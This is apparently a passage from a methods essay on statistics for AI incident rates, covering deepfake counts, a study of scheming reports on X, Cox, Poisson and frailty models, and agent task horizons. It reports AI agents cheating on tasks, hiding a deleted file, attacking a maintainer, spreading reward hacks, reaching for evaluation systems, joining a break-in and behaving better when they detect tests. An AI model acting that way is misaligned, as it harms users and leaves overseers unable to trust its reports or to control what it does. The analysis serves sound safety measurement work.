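The deepfake data have no mandatory record and no equivalent of miles. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents, covered in 1,114 press reports from March 2017 to September 2025. As a proxy for exposure, they took the stars that users had given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date. For media attention they used the worldwide volume of Google searches for "deepfake". Their model has this form:

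expected incidents = exposure × exp(a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × media attention)

Here t is time, and the data determine a and the three b values. Each month's excess risk is the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected incidents. It measures the part that tool availability, searches and the overall trend don't explain.

The excess shifted upward in March 2022 and stayed up for the remaining 43 months. Raw counts stayed near zero until the end of 2022 and surged only in 2023, so Abraham and colleagues conclude that the adjustments revealed the change a year early. They got the same two-stage pattern when they varied the half-life of the stars and several statistical settings.

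The date of the break is less certain than the pattern. When the algorithm divides the same series into five periods instead of three, October 2021 to December 2022 becomes a transition, and the high-risk period begins in 2023, as in the raw counts. Abraham and colleagues link the break in March 2022 to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both tools seem to date from 2023, too late to have caused it.

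The exposure proxy is weaker still. A star is roughly a programmer's bookmark. It doesn't show whether that person ever made a deepfake, and it leaves out everyone who used a commercial app. If the use of deepfake tools grew tenfold while the number of stars doubled, incidents per star would rise fivefold even if each use were no more dangerous. Testing half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months can't detect this, because every version relies on the same stars. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

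The media adjustment is uncertain too. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 percent more reported incidents, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). It is also unclear which caused which. Public attention leads journalists to report more deepfakes, but a shocking deepfake also leads people to search for the word, as happened with fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024. When incidents drive searches, adjusting for searches removes some of the real increase in harm.

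Measuring AI incidents as a share of all AI news is a simpler adjustment with the same weakness. The OECD (2025) observes that this share has fallen, even though incidents seem to attract more attention. The decline would be reassuring if AI news grew in step with AI use, but news coverage may grow because of elections, share prices or product launches.

### Scheming reports on X

News-based databases miss most of the incidents that matter for loss of control, since few journalists write about a coding agent that ignored an instruction. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for these incidents instead. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the AI's developers or users did not intend. They also include "scheming-related" behaviour that is either covert or aimed at unintended goals, but not both, such as openly disobeying a user. Their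 work became the prototype for the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with money from the UK's AI Security Institute (The News International, *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month*, 2026).

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model kept 183,420 posts that might describe scheming. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. This left 895 posts. Merging duplicates and excluding experiments reduced these to 698 incidents.

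The highest-scoring incident, with an 8, involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Most of the other incidents were much less serious, and 516 of the 698 scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have left only 182 incidents, so the count depends heavily on the threshold. The growth in the count is less likely to come from the scoring, because the same model scored posts from the whole period. The model's agreement with the human consensus on 52 test posts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two human reviewers.

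Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI, which rose 1.3-fold. General growth in talk about scheming, or in complaints about AI, therefore explains only part of the increase.

The comparison can't control for the use of AI agents, which nobody has measured publicly. During those five months, developers released OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for agents, and several new coding models. If reporting rose 1.7-fold, then danger per use multiplied by the amount of use rose by a factor of 4.9 / 1.7, or about 2.9. The change in danger per use is that factor divided by the growth in use.

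| Growth in agent use over the period | Implied change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 times higher |
| Doubled | 1.4 times higher |
| Tripled | 5% lower |
| Rose fivefold | 43% lower |

The table also assumes that the number of screened posts tracks the chance of a report, which it may not. Users may have learned to recognise scheming and attach a screenshot, which would raise the number of posts scoring 5 or more without raising the total much. Or the incidents may have caused some of the extra discussion, in which case dividing by 1.7 removes part of a real increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they lack data on the total number of interactions and can't separate a greater tendency to scheme from wider use or changes in reporting.

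Later counts complicate the trend. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The daily rate nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 9.9, but this only brought it back to about its level of February and March. It had been 10.0 in the last month of the original study. The 30 days to 7 August set a record with 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

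It seems unlikely that agent use halved between March and June. The dip may reflect safer models, fewer people posting, or a change in how the observatory collects posts. The press accounts don't describe the search terms, scoring model or threshold behind the later figures, so joining them to the original series is risky. Fitting a trend to June and July alone would show a monthly doubling, despite almost no growth between March and July.

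The observatory's researchers caution that public posts on X give only a partial picture, according to *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (The News International, 2026). The missing part may be large. The observatory had found 1,664 incidents by 9 August, while *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour in September 2026. The two figures use different definitions, so one shouldn't be divided by the other, but the gap suggests that the public count could change considerably as people become more or less willing to report incidents.

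### The minimum data for a usable rate

AI agents need an equivalent of California's collision reports and mileage totals. Since no developer notices every failure, they also need an estimate of how many go unseen. A usable rate would be

incident rate = incidents found / (exposure × share monitored × share of failures caught)

A developer could estimate the share of incidents its monitors catch by planting known failures among its agents' work and counting how many the monitors flag. Suppose it finds 40 incidents in 10 million agent hours, monitors half of those hours, and catches 80 percent of planted failures. Correcting for both gives a rate of 10 incidents per million hours. In the next quarter, it finds 90 incidents in 20 million hours, monitors 90 percent of those hours, and still catches 80 percent of planted failures. The count has more than doubled and the count per hour has risen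 by an eighth, but the corrected rate has fallen to 6.25 incidents per million hours.

| Data to publish every month | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A fixed definition of an incident, with severity levels and the date of any change | Keeps counts comparable over time |
| A unique number for each incident, the model involved, and the dates it happened and came to light | Prevents double counting and allows for delays |
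| Agent hours for each model, broken down by what the agents had permission to do | Supplies the exposure |
| The share of hours monitored and the share of planted failures caught | Separates danger from detection |

Permissions matter because an agent has fewer chances to do harm in an hour of summarising documents than in an hour of controlling a company's servers. If agents become faster, they will take more actions per hour, and incidents per hour may rise even if incidents per action stay the same, so developers should ideally publish both rates. Planted failures may be easier to spot than those of a model that is trying to hide them. The corrected rate could then be too low, and the error would grow if models became better at concealment.

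Some of this is already on the policy agenda. Abraham and colleagues recommend standard categories, reporting deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity, and legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. The observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. If companies disclosed only incidents, the last two rows of the table would be missing, and a developer that searched hard for failures would look more dangerous than one that barely searched.

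## Estimating the effect of capability with Cox regression

Once failure rates are comparable across AI systems, a modeller can ask whether more capable systems fail more often. The standard tool is a regression model by the British statistician David Cox. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, wrote the hazard rate of an individual with covariate x, here a capability score, as

h(t|x) = h0(t) × exp(b × x)

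The baseline hazard, h0(t), is the hazard at time t for a system with a capability score of zero. Each extra point of capability multiplies the hazard by exp(b), the hazard ratio. If b is 0.7, one extra point roughly doubles the hazard. If b is zero, capability makes no difference, and if b is negative, more capable systems have a lower hazard.

Cox tried the model on 42 leukaemia patients in remission, half of whom received a drug. He estimated b at 1.65 for patients without the drug, so their hazard of relapse was 5.2 times that of the patients who received it. He got this figure without assuming anything about how the risk of relapse changes during remission.

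### What each failure contributes

Suppose three AI agents with capability scores of 0, 1 and 2 are running, and one of them fails. The chance that it was a particular agent is that agent's hazard divided by the sum of all three hazards. The baseline appears in every term, so it cancels:

chance that agent i was the one that failed = exp(b × x_i) / Σ exp(b × x_j)

The sum covers every agent at risk at that moment. With b = 0.7, the three relative hazards are 1, 2.01 and 4.06, which add up to 7.07. The most capable agent's chance is 4.06 / 7.07, or 57 percent.

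| Value of b | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.7 | 57% | 28% | 14% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

Multiplying these chances over all the failures in a dataset gives the partial likelihood, and the estimate of b is the value that makes it largest. Cox first called this a conditional likelihood, but renamed it in 1975 after other statisticians questioned the description. He later told the statistician Reid that it had been a form of conditional likelihood.

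Periods without failures contribute nothing to the estimate of b, because the baseline hazard could have been zero throughout them. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far therefore gives no information about b, although it does put a weak upper limit on the hazard rate. Modellers can fit a Cox model only to precursors, and the b they get measures how capability affects the rate of precursors.

It is doubtful whether that b also applies to catastrophes. Cox discusses a similar problem in engineering, where manufacturers test parts under high stress to predict how they will fail in normal use. He argues that this works only if the basic process of failure is the same at every level of stress, which is likely only when one kind of failure predominates. The process that leads an agent to delete the wrong file is probably different from the one that leads it to evade a shutdown.

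### When every system has the same score

If all three agents have a score of 2, each has a relative hazard of 4.06 and a chance of one third. The chance is one third for any value of b, because a score that every agent shares cancels, just as the baseline does.

Nearly equal scores are almost as uninformative. In Cox's formulas, the information a failure provides about b is the variance of the scores among the systems at risk, with each system weighted by its hazard. When b is close to zero, scores of 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 0.67, while scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 have a variance of 0.0067. A modeller with the second group would need a hundred times as many failures to estimate b with the same precision.

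Frontier capability, meaning the level of the world's most capable AI, has only one value on any date, so this method can't separate its effect from that of calendar time. Suppose the hazard of some kind of AI accident rose from 1 to 4 percent a year over four years, while frontier capability rose from 0 to 2. Each row below fits that history exactly.

| Value of b | Baseline hazard over the four years | Hazard after four more years with capability frozen |
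|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rises from 1% to 4% | 16% |
| 0.69 | Stays at 1% | 4% |
| 1.39 | Falls from 1% to 0.25% | 1% |

The last column assumes that the baseline continues its trend. The baseline might rise because more people run AI agents, or fall because safeguards improve. The predictions for a pause differ greatly between rows, and we can't tell which is right from worldwide data, however much we have, without a further assumption. A modeller can get a single answer by assuming a constant baseline, but the answer then comes from that assumption.

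The problem is even worse for an irreversible loss of control because only one world is at risk. The chance that it was the one that failed would be 1, whatever the value of b.

To estimate b, a modeller needs systems that differ in capability on the same date. Such systems exist because companies and users keep running old models after new ones appear. But comparing them misses any effect that frontier models have on all systems at once, for example if attackers use stronger models to learn how to subvert weaker ones.

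The estimate of b also depends on what t measures. If t is the calendar date, the partial likelihood compares systems that were running on the same day. If t is the time since release, it compares a model in its third month in 2024 with another in its third month in 2026. This gives a wide range of scores, but b also includes the effect of everything else that changed in those two years.

### Upgrades and repeated failures

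Covariates in Cox's model can change over time. At each failure, the calculation uses each system's capability score at that moment. Suppose an agent runs on a model with a score of 0 for three months, switches to a model with a score of 1, and fails at the end of month 5. The dataset should have one row for months 0 to 3 with a score of 0 and no failure, and another for months 3 to 5 with a score of 1 and a failure at the end. A single row with the final score would attribute the weaker model's three months without failure to the stronger model, making capability look safer than it is.

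According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Cox regression model*, models with covariates that change over time are extremely difficult to use for predicting survival times, because they don't specify the future course of those covariates. Forecasting AI failures with such a model would therefore require a separate forecast of capability.

In Cox's leukaemia data, a patient left the comparison after relapsing, but an AI agent can fail, restart and fail again. Per Kragh Andersen and Richard Gill extended the model to repeated failures in 1982. A system stays in the comparison after it fails, and each failure adds a factor to the partial likelihood. The simplest form assumes that earlier failures affect later ones only through the covariates, so an agent that has failed nine times has the same hazard as one with the same score that has never failed.

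For AI agents, this assumption can be badly wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The effect carried over to a fresh problem, on which 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

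A hundred cheats in one network may therefore stem from only a few. If failures came in batches of ten that always occurred together, 160 failures would carry about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the correct standard error of b would be 3.2 times the one calculated by assuming independence. Modellers can allow for this by treating each network as a single unit when they calculate the standard error. They can also add the number of cheating neighbours as a covariate, but if capable agents start more of these cascades, this adjustment removes part of the effect of capability. Frailty, an unmeasured difference that makes some systems more likely to fail, can also produce repeated failures and needs separate treatment.

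### Counts and exposure in Poisson regression

Incident data often consist of monthly totals without exact times. Poisson regression suits such data:

expected failures = exposure × exp(a + b × x)

Here exp(a) is the failure rate of a system with a score of zero, and exp(b) is again the ratio for each extra point. Suppose three models have the following records.

| Capability score | Failures | Agent hours | Failures per million hours |
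|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 million | 2 |
| 1 | 24 | 6 million | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 million | 8 |

The most capable model has the fewest failures only because people used it least. The failure rate per hour of work doubles with each point of capability, so the coefficient b is ln 2, or about 0.69. A Cox regression also needs to account for differences in use. The modeller can measure time in hours worked, or multiply each system's hazard by its hours of work per day.

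Cox checked his leukaemia result in a similar way, by assuming constant rates. The patients on the drug had 9 relapses in 359 weeks at risk. For the others, he gives 22 relapses in 182 weeks, but the 22 must be a slip, since his table lists only 21 patients in that group. With 21, the rates are 2.5 and 11.5 percent a week and their ratio is 4.6, close to the 5.2 from the partial likelihood. The 95 percent range for the logarithm of the ratio was 0.83 to 2.43 with constant rates and 0.78 to 2.60 without them, so leaving the baseline free reduced precision only slightly.

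Switching from Cox to Poisson regression does not solve the problem, because Poisson regression requires the modeller to choose a form for the baseline, a. If a is constant while both capability and failures rise over the years, b will absorb the whole increase, whatever caused it. Giving each month its own value of a avoids this, but the monthly values then absorb anything that all systems share, including frontier capability.

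The basic Poisson model also assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Cheating that spreads between agents makes some months far worse than others, so the variance will exceed the mean. The usual remedy is a negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter for this variation.

### Testing for a constant ratio

A single value of b implies that the hazard ratio between two systems stays constant over time. This may not hold for AI, because developers fix many of a new model's faults in its first weeks. A new model could start with three times the hazard of an older one and later have the same hazard.

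To test this, Cox let the ratio in the leukaemia data drift over time by replacing b with b + g × (t - 10), where t is in weeks. Adding g barely improved the fit, and the 95 percent range for g was -0.12 to 0.14. He concluded that the data were consistent with a constant ratio. But with only 30 relapses, the test could not rule out large changes. The ratio would quadruple in ten weeks if g were 0.14, and fall by 70 percent if g were -0.12.

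Another check uses Schoenfeld residuals. Each residual is the failed system's score minus the hazard-weighted average score of all systems at risk. With the three agents and b = 0.7, the weighted average is 1.43, so the residual is 0.57 if the most capable agent fails and -1.43 if the least capable fails. If b is constant, the residuals should average about zero throughout the period. If they are mostly positive early in the period and mostly negative later, b has fallen. This seems quite possible for AI, because training methods change from one generation of models to the next.

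### Few failures and covariates that rise together

The precision of b depends on the number of failures, regardless of how many hours pass without one. If the three agents' scores stay the same and the estimate of b is 0.7, Cox's formula gives these approximate ranges for the hazard ratio.

| Failures | 95 percent range for the hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 to 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 to 4.7 |
| 40 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
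| 160 | 1.6 to 2.5 |

Ten failures are too few even to establish that capability raises the hazard. With only four failures and a true b of 0.7, there is also an 11 percent chance that all four come from the most capable agent. In that case, the partial likelihood keeps rising as b increases, so b has no finite estimate.

Serious incidents are rare enough for this to matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found four, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the open internet. Four incidents with one underlying cause provide almost no evidence about the effect of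 capability. The 481 million transcripts are also a poor measure of exposure, because a first scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them.

Several influences on the hazard also tend to rise together. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as significantly more capable than any before it, more autonomous in use, and apparently the best aligned the company had released. A regression can separate the effects of capability and autonomy only by using systems in which the two differ. If their correlation across systems is 0.95, the variance of each estimated effect is about ten times what it would be with no correlation, and at 0.99 it is about fifty times.

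Dropping autonomy from the regression would make the estimate of b more precise, but b would then include the danger from whatever extra autonomy usually accompanies capability. A regulator deciding whether to allow a stronger model might want this combined effect, while a company deciding what permissions to give the model needs the two effects separately.

### Comparisons of misbehaviour across models

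The widest comparison of current models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

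| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The strongest models clearly did not cheat the most. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that it also solved the hardest simulated network the institute had built for testing cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

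A simple regression on the tracker's figures would probably give a negative b, but it would partly compare developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Giving each developer its own baseline removes that difference by comparing each model only with others from the same company. Newer models still cheat less. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But within a company, a newer model is usually both more capable and more recently safety-trained, so its lower rate can't be attributed to either one. The individual figures are also imprecise, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5.

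Older comparisons give mixed results. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 percent of its runs, and the later o3 hacked it in 88 percent. Because the models could not win honestly, greater skill and persistence could show up only as cheating.

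*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite trend when it tested whether models would continue misaligned actions already under way. Claude 3 Haiku continued in about 42 percent of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 6 percent. Release date predicted the result better than size did. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku continued in less than 10 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which the paper attributes to Haiku's more recent safety training. Because the smaller model is also the newer one, this comparison helps separate the effects of size and release date, but it covers only one pair of models.

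*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports misalignment rates from 22 to 98 percent across ten model variants, eight of them above 65 percent. It singles out high-performing models such as Gemini 3 Flash for choosing roundabout ways to conceal a violation. A developer's newer models aren't always better aligned than its older ones. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.8 better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment, but later judged Claude Mythos 5 slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

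The AI Security Institute looked directly at whether cheating changes with capability. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as capability increased. The institute thinks the details of a model's training, including alignment training, matter a good deal alongside raw capability. That fits the mixed results better than a single value of b, whether positive or negative. The effect of capability on small failures seems to depend on the task and on what the developer did about those failures, and among recent models the falls in failure rates are at least as striking as the rises.

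Some of the recent improvement may come from models recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 therefore cheated 40 percent less than Fable 5.1 when the line was absent and 87 percent less when it was present. peralice calls these quick experiments very tentative. But if more capable models are better at spotting tests and behave better when they do, estimates of b from test results will be lower than its value in ordinary use.

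### How small failures can become rarer and more dangerous

Because the catastrophe rate is the precursor rate times the chance of escalation, the two coefficients add if both factors change exponentially with capability:

b for catastrophes = b for precursors + b for escalation

Suppose each point of capability halves the rate of failures but makes each failure ten times as likely to escalate to catastrophe. The coefficients are -0.69 and 2.30, which add up to 1.61, so the hazard of catastrophe grows fivefold with every point. A Cox regression on the failures alone would correctly estimate the first coefficient, but capability would then appear to make AI safer.

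Anthropic described something like this in its system card for Mythos Preview, quoted in the LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. The company considered the model its best aligned by a significant margin, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats the company's analogy that a careful, experienced mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because a more skilled guide can lead more dangerous climbs.

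Greater skill can make an individual failure worse. A model that can break into a well-defended network can do more damage when it exceeds its instructions than one that can't. Users may also respond to a low failure rate by granting more permissions and checking less often. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, which would also make their measured failure rates too low.

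In AISI's most striking case, the model was dangerous because it persisted. A faulty setup had made a test impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. A table of cheating rates counts that run the same as one in which a model looked up an answer online.

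Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate in the tracker, nearly 80 times that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest. For equal amounts of use, GPT-6.2 Astra would be more dangerous only if each of its cheats were more than about 80 times as likely to lead to a catastrophe as one of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Nobody has measured this relative likelihood per cheat for any pair of models.

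## Hidden differences between systems and frailty models

Two AI agents with the same capability score can carry very different risks, for example because one operator grants broad permissions and the other doesn't. A Cox model treats them as identical unless someone has measured the difference. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, addressed the same problem in human death rates. They gave each person a frailty, Z, which is a hidden number that multiplies that person's hazard rate:

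hazard of unit i = Z_i × h(t)

Modellers usually set the average frailty at the start to 1, so h(t) is the hazard of an average unit. A unit with a frailty of 2 always has twice that hazard.

### Why the frail leave first

Suppose a company deploys many AI agents and permanently withdraws each one after its first serious failure. Half the agents have a constant hazard of 2 percent a month and half have a constant hazard of 20 percent, so the average hazard starts at 11 percent. After a year, 79 percent of the safer agents and 9 percent of the riskier ones are still running, so the riskier agents make up only a tenth of the survivors. The average hazard among survivors has fallen to 3.9 percent, although no agent has become safer.

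| Month | Riskier agents' share of survivors | Average rate, unchanging agents | Average rate, every agent's hazard doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% a month | 11% a month |
| 3 | 37% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 25% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| 12 | 10% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 24 | 1% | 2.2% | 8.0% |

The share of riskier agents applies to the case where no agent changes. In the last column, upgrades make the agents more capable and double every agent's hazard each year. The average rate still falls by half in the first year. It reaches its lowest point, 5.3 percent, around month 14, and rises only once nearly all the riskier agents have gone. An analyst with a year of data would see a clear improvement even though each agent's hazard had doubled.

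An agent that has survived a year deserves more trust than a new one because it is probably one of the safer kind. But running for a year won't make a new agent safer, so the company shouldn't expect the falling rate to apply to its next deployment.

In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) collected many illusions of this sort and applied them to machines as well as people. For example, a high rate of early breakdowns may come from a few defective machines rather than a risky early phase that every machine goes through. A safety improvement can even raise the failure rate observed later. If closer supervision halved every agent's hazard for the first six months of the example, the observed rate at month 12 would be 5.0 percent instead of 3.9 percent, because more of the riskier agents would still be running.

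### The gamma formula

Frailty usually varies more smoothly than in the example, and modellers often give it a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of v. Balan and Putter (2020), in *A tutorial on frailty models*, derive the result. A unit with frailty Z survives to time t with probability exp(-Z × H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard of an average unit. Averaging over the gamma distribution gives the share of the population that survives:

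S(t) = [1 + v × H(t)]^(-1/v)

The population's hazard rate is the speed at which -ln S(t) grows:

population hazard = h(t) / [1 + v × H(t)]

The factor 1 / [1 + v × H(t)] is the average frailty of the survivors. With v = 1, it falls to one half when an average unit's cumulative hazard reaches 1. If v is zero, all units are alike and the population hazard equals h(t).

If every unit's hazard doubles each year, the top and bottom of the fraction eventually grow at the same rate, and the population hazard levels off at ln 2 / v. With v = 1, that is 0.69 a year, even though each unit's hazard keeps doubling. Vaupel and Yashin treat the fact that human death rates level off at advanced ages as a clue to this kind of hidden difference. In the 1979 paper, Vaupel and colleagues concluded that standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age.

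Frailty also distorts Cox regression. Balan and Putter simulated 10,000 individuals whose hazards depended on two covariates, each with a coefficient of 1. When they left one out, the estimate for the other fell to 0.70, so its hazard ratio appeared to be 2.0 instead of 2.7. The ratio also appeared to shrink over time, because survivors with high values of the measured covariate tended to have low values of the omitted one.

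*How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) shows the same effect in an idealised medical trial. A treatment halves the hazard for everyone who takes it, but an unmeasured genetic difference makes the observed ratio move towards 1 over time. If capability doubles each AI system's hazard and v is 1, the observed ratio falls from 2 to 1.33 by the time an average system in the less capable group has a cumulative hazard of 1. A modeller might then wrongly conclude that capability's effect on the hazard fades over time.

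### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model have the same weights, and one developer's products often share training methods and safeguards. A shared frailty model gives each such group a single hidden multiplier:

hazard of system j in group i = Z_i × exp(b × x_ij) × h0(t)

Once Z_i is fixed, the model treats failures within the group as independent. But nobody knows Z_i, so a failure in one copy is evidence about all the others. Suppose a group of average frailty would have had E failures by now, and this group has had N. With gamma frailty, the group's expected multiplier is

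(1/v + N) / (1/v + E)

This is the same update as for the gamma prior on one unknown rate. If v is 1 and E is 2, a group with six failures has an expected multiplier of 2.3, and a group with none has 0.33. With v at 1, the first failure in a group doubles the estimated hazard of every other copy.

Agents can also fail together because they meet the same trigger or copy each other. Both seem to have happened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents joined one break-in. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set no model had ever solved. It also quotes an agent that gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

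As with the cheats in Vaid's networks, an analyst shouldn't count each participant as an independent failure. If n agents' outcomes have a correlation of ρ (rho) with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent agents:

effective number = n / [1 + (n - 1) × ρ]

Suppose 250 of the 500 agents in a test join a break-in, and an analyst wants to estimate the share that would join in general.

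| Correlation between agents | Effective number of agents | Approximate 95 percent range for the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 46% to 54% |
| 0.01 | 83 | 39% to 61% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 0.5 | 2 | Almost anything |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small test, makes the range about two and a half times as wide.

The error is even larger for the frequency of break-ins. If the test took a million agent hours, 250 independent failures would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 12 percent. But there was only one break-in, which is consistent with any rate from 0.025 to 5.6 per million hours. A hazard model should count the break-in once and record the number of participants as a measure of its size, since an attack by 250 agents may do more damage than one by a single agent.

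Instead of adjusting the standard errors, one can estimate the shared frailty directly, as Balan and Putter describe. Both methods need many groups. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and running another ten thousand copies of one model adds little information about how much models or developers differ.

### A half-life for tasks

Hidden differences are also central to a dispute about how AI agents fail at ordinary work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures how long people take to complete software tasks and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time of tasks at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that success on METR's 170 tasks fell with length roughly as if agents had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work:

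chance of success = 2^(-t / T50)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and T50 is the 50 percent horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. This pattern would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. The formula also implies that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had then tested, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, to be within the margin of error.

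The event in this model is failure at a task, such as writing code that doesn't pass an automatic check. Such a failure is not a catastrophe and usually not a precursor to one. METR found that the 50 percent horizon doubled every seven months, so in Ord's model the failure rate per minute halves every seven months. This decline reflects a gain in capability, which may raise the hazard of catastrophe. The minutes also refer to the time a human would need for the task, and METR (2026) warns against reading a time horizon as how long an AI can work independently.

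Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

chance of success = exp[-(t / s)^k]

The constant s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Constant and falling hazards give different predictions for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

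| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The data can't determine the shape of the curve at such extremes. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve, and each was the better fit for seven AI models. Yet Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Even the 50 percent horizons depend on modelling choices, since METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' results by up to 20 percent.

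### Whether mixed difficulty explains the decline

In a footnote to his first paper, Ord pointed out that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Averaging over them would make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant within every task, as in the earlier example of two groups of agents. Hard tasks cause most of the failures among short tasks. Among long tasks, the agent already has almost no chance at the hard ones, so additional length lowers the average success rate less and less. A further problem with the human figure of 0.37 is that it pools people of different ability.

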